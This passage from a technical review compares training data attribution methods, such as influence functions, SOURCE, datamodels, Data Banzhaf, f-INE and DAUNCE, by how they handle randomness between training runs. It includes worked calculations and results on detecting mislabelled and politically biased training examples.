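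To find out what helps, Lee and colleagues removed each of the four kinds of arithmetic text in turn and trained with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks. Without arithmetic facts, it solved 126. Someone choosing data for a new model could rely on this result, but a single block's score from one run would be almost useless to them.

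These comparisons come from one small language model learning one task. Fine-tuned models may agree better, since they start from the same pretrained weights.

### Were the earlier methods judged unfairly?

Ilyas and Engstrom test every method on runs that share the same random draws. They say that earlier methods predict the average over runs. Even a perfect prediction of that average would miss effects specific to a single run, so part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 may come from the choice of target.

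We can estimate how large that part could be. Suppose the exact scores from two runs correlate at q across the training examples. If each score is an average effect plus an independent deviation for that run, the average effects correlate with any one run's scores at √q. If the effects of training examples are additive, a perfect prediction of the average effects could reach an LDS of at most √q. Dividing the observed LDS of 0.25 by this limit gives the method's correlation with the average effects.

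| Correlation q between exact scores from two runs | Highest LDS for a perfect prediction of the average | Correlation with average effects implied by an LDS of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If q were 0.08, the highest value in Lee and colleagues' comparison of seeds, the limit would be 0.28. The choice of target would explain nearly the whole gap on CIFAR-10 if q were that low for the ResNet-9, and almost none of it if q were close to 1. Chen and colleagues calculated exact scores for ten ResNet-9 runs, so correlating these with each other would give q without further training. Correlating TRAK's scores with the average of the ten would also test TRAK against a target closer to the proper one.

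For fine-tuned language models, the choice of target is probably a smaller part of the explanation. When Vary and colleagues compared EK-FAC's predictions on GPT-2 with averages over seeds, the correlation was only about 0.50, even after they corrected for noise. On Gemma-2B, a method that correctly predicted the average effects should have done better than chance unless the effects in different runs were almost unrelated. The earlier methods evidently make substantial errors of their own. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC only with TRAK and EK-FAC.

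### A question about the finished model

Bae and colleagues, who argue that influence functions answer a local question about the finished model, state it as a minimization problem. The problem leaves out changes that have little to do with the removed example z, such as the better fit to all the other examples that further training would bring. Starting from the finished weights θˢ, find the weights θ that minimize

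(1/n) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The term D penalizes changes in the predictions on the training examples. For common losses, it amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to those of the finished model, with a strength set by the damping δ. Without the second term, the finished model would already minimize the objective, no matter how early its training stopped.

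The solution to this problem is the proximal Bregman response function. An influence function with damping and a suitable curvature matrix approximates it to first order. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula as the exact influence on a different object, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation for language models.

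Starting from the finished weights is not enough to make influence functions match retraining. When Bae and colleagues did this with the ordinary training loss, the Pearson correlations across five networks ranged from −0.28 to 0.51. The correlations were high only with the two penalties, and even then the rank correlation for one small convolutional network was just 0.52.

High agreement shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that its answer is useful. Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need the exact effect of retraining. That seems reasonable for searching the training data, where a person can check the examples found. The argument is weaker for data selection, which always involves training a new model. The calculated answer also depends on δ, which the user chooses.

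Answering the local question doesn't require training a new model from scratch, so it avoids the randomness of retraining, but the randomness that produced θˢ remains. The local question concerns only a small adjustment to the finished model, whereas MAGIC estimates how the run would have ended if z had been missing throughout, taking into account when z appeared.

### SOURCE, a cheaper approximation

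Differentiation through training is older than MAGIC. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) traces attribution along a single run to work by Hara and colleagues, who asked what would change if an example were missing from one particular step. Their approach needs the model's state at every step, which is impractical for a large model. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed SOURCE, which needs only a few checkpoints; they used six.

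SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as statistically constant within each one. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that this approximation turns the long product over training steps into matrix exponentials, which SOURCE computes with EK-FAC.

A single direction with curvature h shows what this does. A change to the weights in this direction shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηh at each later step, where η is the step size. If an example pushes the weights by the same amount at each of K steps, the pushes that remain at the end add up to about

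(1 − e^(−ηKh)) / h.

An influence function without damping multiplies the same gradient by 1/h. The table compares the two for ηK = 100, an invented value.

| Curvature h | Influence function | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 0 | Undefined | 100 |

The influence function and SOURCE agree in steep directions. In flat directions, the influence function assumes that training reached the minimum, while SOURCE allows only as much movement as K steps could produce. This limit avoids the very large multipliers that probably made influence functions disagree between runs in K and Søgaard's experiment. SOURCE may therefore be more stable across seeds, but that would need a direct test.

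MAGIC calculates an exact derivative for one run, whereas the SOURCE paper defines its target as the average output over random draws. The paper therefore tests SOURCE on 100 random subsets, with 5 to 100 retrained models for each. It reports better predictions than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Lee and colleagues planned to compare SOURCE with MAGIC, but SOURCE exceeded their 24-hour limit while still preparing its first segment.

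### The cost of averaging exact scores

The number of seeds needed to recover the average effect from exact scores depends on q. The average over R seeds has a correlation of 1/√(1 + λ/R) with the true average effects, where λ = (1 − q)/q is the noise-to-signal ratio across training examples.

| Correlation q between exact scores from two runs | Seeds needed for a correlation of 0.9 | Cost for one output, in training runs |
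|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 15–25 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 39–65 |
| 0.08 | 49 | 147–245 |
| 0.02 | 209 | 627–1,045 |

The last column multiplies the number of seeds by the compute MAGIC uses per seed, which is equivalent to three to five training runs. The total is still far less compute than leave-one-out retraining takes, because each backward pass scores all the training examples.

Even with a correlation of 0.9 across a dataset, the scores for individual examples can be unreliable. In the invented case from earlier, removing one example changed the loss by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.022 between runs that shared their draws. Exact scores with the same mean and spread would have to be averaged over about 2,000 seeds for the effect to reach two standard errors. Paired retraining with shared seeds needs the same number, because an exact calculation removes the error within each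 run but not the differences between runs.

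## Trials of scores that average over runs or describe their spread

Besides averaging exact scores over seeds, experimenters can average influence over random subsets of the data.

### Influence averaged over random subsets

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for individual training images that change how a network classifies individual test images. They defined influence as the increase in the probability of a correct answer when the training image is in the training set. For a dataset of 50,000 images, leave-one-out retraining would take about five million runs to estimate all these probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.1.

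Instead, they trained each network on a random 70% of the data. The influence of z on z′ is then

(share of networks trained with z that classify z′ correctly) − (share of networks trained without z that do).

They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on a given image and 1,200 were not. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes is at most √(0.25/2,800 + 0.25/1,200), or about 0.017. This bound includes both training noise and the effect of the other images that change between subsets.

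However, a score computed from random subsets measures something slightly different from leave-one-out influence. Each of two identical images has no leave-one-out influence, but it keeps about 30% of the pair's effect in this score, because 30% of the random subsets that contain one copy lack the other.

Feldman and Zhang then selected pairs of images from the same class in which the influence was at least 0.15 and the training image's self-influence was at least 0.25. This gave 35 pairs on MNIST, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. To check the selection, they repeated it on CIFAR-100 with two sets of 2,000 networks, which gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of the pairs in each set also appeared in the other. Agreement was clearly worse at an influence threshold of 0.1. They attribute this mainly to selection bias, because some pairs cross the threshold partly because of noise.

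They also tested the CIFAR-100 pairs by retraining without any of the training images in them. Test accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. Most of the loss was therefore on the test images that the scores had predicted would be affected. This is good evidence for the pairs as a group, though it doesn't confirm any particular pair.

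These pairs are unusual. For 774 of the 888 test images, only one training image passed the threshold. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

A faster version of the method failed. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except its last layer, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random subsets. This was 720 times faster per model, but only 38 training images had a self-influence above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks, and most of the 457 pairs it found showed no visual similarity. The fixed layers had already been trained on every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed little of its effect, and averaging over thousands of models could not correct for this.

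### Datamodels

Comparing networks trained with and without the example z treats the effects of all other examples as noise. Datamodels (2022) can account for those effects. As Pan, Ye and colleagues explain in *DAUNCE* (2025), a datamodel predicts a network's output from a list of zeros and ones that records which examples were in the network's training subset. In a linear datamodel, each example's coefficient is its influence score.

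In the earlier invented dataset of 50,000 examples, comparing group averages took 240,000 runs to bring an effect of 0.001 to two standard errors. Ordinary least-squares regression would take about 90,000 runs if σ = 0.05, because with M runs and n examples, each coefficient has a variance of about 4σ²/(M − n).

The saving depends on how much of the variation comes from the data. The data's share was 83% in that invented case, but only 23% for a typical CIFAR-10 image in the experiments of Vary and colleagues. Regression can remove at most that 23%, and the training noise remains. Penalizing large coefficients allows regression with fewer runs than examples, but it shrinks weak effects towards zero, and most single examples have weak effects.

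### The cost of an ensemble

Gradient-based estimators can benefit from averaging over far fewer models than a subset experiment needs. When K and Søgaard averaged scores over 20 models, most gradient-based scores became far more consistent.

The cost still grows with the size of the ensemble. According to *f-INE*, computing TRAK scores takes on the order of

M(nk² + k³)

operations, where M is the number of models, n the number of training examples and k the dimension of the projected gradients. Ten models therefore take ten times as much computation as one, on top of ten training runs.

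In 2024, Deng and colleagues proposed ensembles that need less compute because they use dropout masks or LoRA adapters instead of full retraining. Several masks or adapters can share one trained model, but they then share the noise from that model's training, so adding more of them can't average it out.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the noise in one model's predictions has twice the variance of the average prediction over many models, and that half of this noise comes from the full training run and half from the mask or adapter. The last column gives the correlation with retrained outputs as a share of the correlation that unlimited full runs would reach.

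| Ensemble | Full training runs | Share of the highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 58% |
| 10 variants of one model | 1 | 69% |
| 50 variants of one model | 1 | 70% |
| 10 variants of each of 5 models | 5 | 91% |
| 10 separate models | 10 | 91% |

Variants are worth using here, but only alongside several full runs. Five runs with ten variants each do about as well as ten separate runs, while 50 variants of a single run do barely better than ten variants of it. The best mix depends on how much of the noise comes from differences between runs and how much from differences between variants of the same run. Comparing scores from variants of the same model with scores from variants of different models would measure this.

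### Data Banzhaf and noisy accuracy

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, study data valuation, which scores each example by its contribution to a model's overall performance. One use is to decide how to reward people who share data. The utility U(S) is usually the accuracy of a model trained on subset S. The value of example i is a weighted average of U(S with i) − U(S) over subsets S that don't contain i. Three common values differ only in the weights:

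- Leave-one-out uses a single subset, the whole dataset without i.
- The Shapley value gives each size of subset the same total weight.
- The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight.

Training noise makes each utility uncertain. Wang and Jia estimated leave-one-out and Shapley values for CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the training seed. The average Spearman correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley. For every k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in the top k% stayed there in all five runs. At k = 50, random rankings would give 6.25%, so the result there is close to chance. In a sample of 20 images, the values of the five mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of the others.

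Averaging each utility over many training runs would solve the problem but take a lot of compute. Wang and Jia instead ask which weights are most robust to noise. They consider two examples i and j where i is better than j by at least τ, on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest change in the utilities that can reverse the order of such a pair.

The result follows from a short calculation. The difference between the two values is proportional to

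Σ c(S) [U(S with i) − U(S with j)],

where S runs over the subsets that contain neither example and c(S) is a weight. With the smallest advantage that the definition allows, this sum equals τ Σ c(S). Measure a change in the utilities by the square root of the sum of its squares. The smallest change that brings the difference to zero is then

τ Σ c(S) / √(2 Σ c(S)²).

This is largest when all the weights are equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value. If one subset had a much larger weight than the rest, a small error in that subset's utility could reverse the order. The table gives the safety margin from this formula in multiples of τ.

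| Number of examples | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 4.1 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 9.2 | 362 |

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially, but so does the number of noisy utilities. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, and if the noise in each utility has standard deviation σ, the total change is about 1,024σ. The margin of 362τ therefore guarantees the order only if σ is below about 0.35τ. In Jordan's experiments, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. At that noise level, τ, the amount by which one image is better than another, would have to exceed 0.42 points, which hardly any pair in a large dataset could satisfy.

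Wang and Jia designed this guarantee for the worst possible noise because the distribution of real training noise is hard to analyse, even for a one-dimensional linear regression with random starting weights. But ordinary training noise isn't chosen to reverse the order of a particular pair, and most of it cancels in an average over many subsets, so Banzhaf rankings can be much steadier than the guarantee implies.

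The Banzhaf value is also efficient to estimate. It equals the expected utility with example i minus the expected utility without it, when a coin flip decides whether each other example is present. The same collection of random subsets can therefore be used to estimate every example's value, much as in Feldman and Zhang's method. Wang and Jia show that no other value in this family has an efficient estimator of this kind. Some of the practical stability thus comes from using many runs for each value, whereas a basic leave-one-out value uses two.

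They report that Banzhaf values worked better than leave-one-out, Shapley and a variant of Shapley at finding mislabelled data and at weighting examples for training. But a Banzhaf value mainly describes an example's contribution to datasets of about half the full size, so it can be high for an example that is redundant in the full dataset.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* includes training noise in its definition of influence. The influence of z is high if an observer can tell from an output, such as the loss on z′, whether the model was trained with z.

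The observer can make two errors. With probability α, the guess is that z was missing when it was present. With probability β, the guess is that z was present when it was missing. *f-INE* summarizes the best achievable combination of the two as

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. If the outputs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in both cases, μ is the average effect divided by σ, apart from the sign convention.

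An observer who accepts a false alarm rate of 5% would detect the absence of an example with μ = 3 about 91% of the time, and one with μ = 1 about 26% of the time. In the invented case from earlier, removing z has an effect of 0.001 and σ is 0.05, so μ is 0.02. The observer would detect the absence of z 5.2% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. By this definition, an ordinary example in a large dataset has almost no influence on a single run.

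A single number can't always rank examples fairly, because an example with a small effect in every run and one with a large effect in a few runs give different trade-offs between α and β. Neither is necessarily easier to detect at every error rate. *f-INE* addresses this problem with a theorem from privacy research. Training consists of many similar steps, and as the number of steps grows, the combined trade-off approaches the one for two normal distributions, which a single number, μ, describes completely. If each of k steps has an influence of μ₁, the total is at most μ₁√k.

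This argument has two weak points. First, the combined trade-off describes an observer who sees the result of every step, and someone who sees only the final model may learn much less. So μ₁√k is an upper limit, and ranking examples by it may not rank them by their actual effects. Second, the theorem requires each step's contribution to become negligible, but experiments on early training suggest that a single small disturbance can decide where a run ends up. An example might therefore have a large effect in only a few runs, and a single number is inadequate in that case.

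### Estimating f-influence from one run

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without z. The estimator, also called f-INE, uses gradients from one run:

1. At regular checkpoints, draw a random batch of other training examples and add z. Average the gradient dot products between the members of this batch and the test example.
2. Draw another random batch without z and calculate the same kind of average.
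3. Subtract a comparable signal from an auxiliary model, to reduce the correlation between checkpoints.
4. After training, try every threshold that could separate the two lists of averages. Calculate α, β and μ at each threshold, and keep the μ that is largest in magnitude.

Both lists come from the same run, in which the model trains on z throughout. For the second list, z is missing only from the batch used for measurement. The estimator therefore compares the effect of z on a batch with the ordinary variation between batches. This comparison is much narrower than the definition's, which is between separate training runs with and without z.

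Keeping the largest μ also favours chance differences in the tails. Suppose both lists contain 100 values from the same distribution. If one value in the first list and five in the second exceed some threshold, the formula gives μ = 0.68 at that threshold, although z has no influence.

*f-INE* presents this sensitivity to tails as an advantage. Its case study examines one instruction from a set written to make a language model more negative about Joe Biden. f-INE gave the instruction a score of 2.64 and placed it in the top 10% of training examples, while LESS gave it 0.04 and did not rank it among the most influential. (The scales differ, so only the rankings are comparable.) The high f-INE score came from a long tail of large gradient similarities in batches without the instruction. But adding one instruction to a batch of 64 could hardly remove a long tail, so other differences between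 the random batches may have contributed.

### Did lower variation bring better predictions?

On Llama-3.1-8B, f-INE's scores varied 64% less across three seeds than LESS's scores did, but examples with an average score near zero can dominate that figure. This is less of a concern because f-INE's scores also varied less in a comparison of only the highest-ranked examples.

Another problem is that the measure, the coefficient of variation, divides by the absolute mean, so shifting scores away from zero lowers it. For example, a score with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a coefficient of 2, but adding 10 to every score lowers the coefficient to about 0.1 without changing the ranking. Keeping the largest μ tends to push scores away from zero, so it may also lower the coefficient. Correlating the rankings from the three seeds would give a fairer comparison.

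Tests of accuracy gave mixed results. The researchers added 50 biased instructions about Biden to the training data, and f-INE placed more than 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a difference of at least eight instructions. f-INE also did better than LESS on instructions about abortion.

On mislabelled images, f-INE performed about as well as TracIn, which does not model training noise. On MNIST, f-INE's average recall was 0.05% better than TracIn's, 3.83% better than that of influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK's. On CIFAR-10, f-INE and TracIn again performed comparably, and the variance of recall over three runs was 0.01 for f-INE and 0.02 for TracIn.

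None of these tests removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, so they don't show whether f-INE predicts if deleting an example will have a detectable effect, which is what the definition concerns. They do suggest that f-INE can find some poisoned data better than LESS, but they don't show that lower variation was the reason.

### Effects on the mean and the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting the whole distribution of outputs after removing a training example. The influence score could then be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the distribution before removal into the one after.

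They illustrate the difference with networks that fit a curve to points with one input variable. Among the training points, x₃₀ has the largest effect on the average prediction at a chosen test input. Removing x₃₁ shifts the average only modestly but makes the predictions vary much more between runs. By Wasserstein distance, x₃₁ is the most influential point. It probably constrains the fitted curves in a region where the other points allow them to differ.

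Invented numbers show how the ranking can change. For two normal distributions, the Wasserstein distance used in the paper is

√((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²).

Suppose the prediction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If removing one point moves the mean to 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, the distance is 1. If removing another moves the mean only to 0.3 but raises the standard deviation to 3, the distance is √(0.09 + 4), or about 2.02. Removing the second point changes the average prediction less, but it makes the prediction from any single run less reliable.

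Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict such changes without retraining. They train many models on the full data, estimate how each model's output would change without the example, and add that change to the output. The adjusted outputs are a predicted sample from the new distribution. If two models output 1 and 3 and the estimated changes are +1 and −1, both adjusted outputs are 2. The average influence is zero, but removing the example is predicted to eliminate the disagreement between the models.

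The estimated changes can come from influence functions or from differentiating through training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiate forwards through the run, updating the derivative at every step. This avoids storing the run but requires carrying a separate derivative for each example or group they might remove. MAGIC works backwards, which suits cases with many training examples and few outputs.

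In one experiment, they trained small networks to predict concrete strength, then compared the leave-one-out effects predicted by differentiating through training with those measured by retraining. The correlation was near zero for single runs but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds, even though the original and retrained models used independent seeds. This is direct evidence that, at least for a small network and dataset, a leave-one-out effect can be real and predictable even when it isn't visible in single runs.

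They also removed random tenths of the data and ranked 20 such subsets by their effects, using 50 seeds for each. The table shows what share of the top tenth in the ranking by mean was also in the top tenth of another ranking. Unrelated rankings would share 10%.

| Task | Mean and Wasserstein distance | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 47% | 8% |
| MNIST | 54% | 11% |

Knowing which subsets shift the mean most therefore did not help find those that change the variance most. Part of this may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 normally distributed outputs has a standard error of about 20%. The top tenth also contains only two of the 20 subsets, although the percentages are averages over many test examples.

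Predicting the spread was harder than predicting the mean. In these experiments, only differentiation through training predicted changes in variance well. However, influence functions found some MNIST examples whose removal reduced the variance, as retraining confirmed.

### When influence functions match differentiation through training

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that training reaches a unique minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a connection to real training that allows many minima. They consider stochastic gradient descent with random batches and follow the derivative of the weights with respect to the weight of one example. Under certain conditions, if a run converges to a local minimum, this derivative converges to

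H⁺ g(z) + a component in flat directions.

H⁺, the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, inverts the curvature in curved directions and is zero in flat ones. The first term is the influence function at the minimum this run reached. The influence function omits the second term, which can depend on the run's history.

The theorem makes six assumptions:

- The gradient of the removed example and the Hessian of the training loss are bounded and change smoothly with the weights.
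- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes proportional to 1/t satisfy this, and a constant step size does not.
- The weights and the derivative stay bounded during training.
- At the minima, the gradient of the removed example has no component in flat directions.
- The curvatures that are not zero stay above some positive limit.
- Near the minima, continuous gradient descent converges uniformly and along paths of limited length.

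These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but they exclude some cases that cause trouble in practice. The third condition rules out the kind of growth that Lee and colleagues saw in their long run. The fifth rules out the near-zero curvatures that can make influence functions unstable. If a run converges to a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to diverge.

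In a test of the theorem on the concrete data, changes predicted by influence functions late in training had a correlation of about 0.9 with those predicted by differentiating through training. Smaller step sizes gave closer agreement. The component in flat directions made almost no difference to the measured outputs.

The result supports computing influence functions for several trained models and using them together. It doesn't imply that the scores from those models will agree, because each run can end at a different minimum, with different curvature and gradients. Both methods also extrapolate from a tiny change in the weight of an example, so they can agree and still mispredict the effect of removing it completely.

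### Covariance across models as a score

Variation between models can also serve as the measurement itself. Suppose training produced weights θ with probability proportional to e^(−βL(θ)), where L is the average training loss and a large β concentrates the probability near its minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this Boltzmann distribution in a second justification of influence functions. If someone reduces the weight of z slightly, by ε, the average loss on z′ changes at the rate

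β × covariance of the loss on z and the loss on z′.

The covariance is taken over models drawn from the original distribution. If models with high loss on z also tend to have high loss on z′, the covariance is positive, and giving z less weight raises the loss on z′. Computing the covariance requires no gradients or inverse Hessian, but real training only roughly resembles drawing from this distribution.

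Pan and colleagues turn a similar idea into a method called DAUNCE. Starting from one trained model, they create K slightly different versions. For each version, they draw a random subset of the data and continue training with random perturbations to the loss. The score for z and z′ is the covariance of their losses across the K versions. They show that, to a first approximation, its expected value is proportional to the influence function. (Their proof gives the random perturbations a variance of 1, but for the uniform distribution they specify it is 1/3. This changes only the scale, so the ranking stays the same.)

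On CIFAR-10, using correlation instead of covariance raised the LDS slightly, from 0.124 to 0.130. Pan and colleagues fitted a curve to the LDS for different numbers of versions:

LDS ≈ 0.16 × (1 − e^(−0.085K)).

According to this curve, ten versions give an LDS of 0.09, 20 give 0.13 and 50 give almost the maximum of 0.16. DAUNCE did better than TRAK and about as well as EK-FAC in their tests, but the low maximum suggests that adding more versions wouldn't make its predictions accurate. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics examples and removed up to 3,000 of the highest-scoring ones. Accuracy fell further when the examples were scored with DAUNCE than with LoGra, a method based on projected gradients.

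Scores for single examples need more caution than these results suggest. With 50 versions, two unrelated losses would typically have a correlation of about ±0.14 by chance. Among 50,000 unrelated training examples, the highest correlation would probably exceed 0.5. Much of this error would not show up in an LDS, but it matters to anyone who inspects the top of a ranking.

The local Bayesian influence function (2025) also uses the covariance of losses across sampled models, and it samples those models from the neighbourhood of one trained model. The results of both methods therefore still depend on the randomness of the run that produced the starting model. Repeating the procedure from several independently trained models would show how much the covariances change from run to run.
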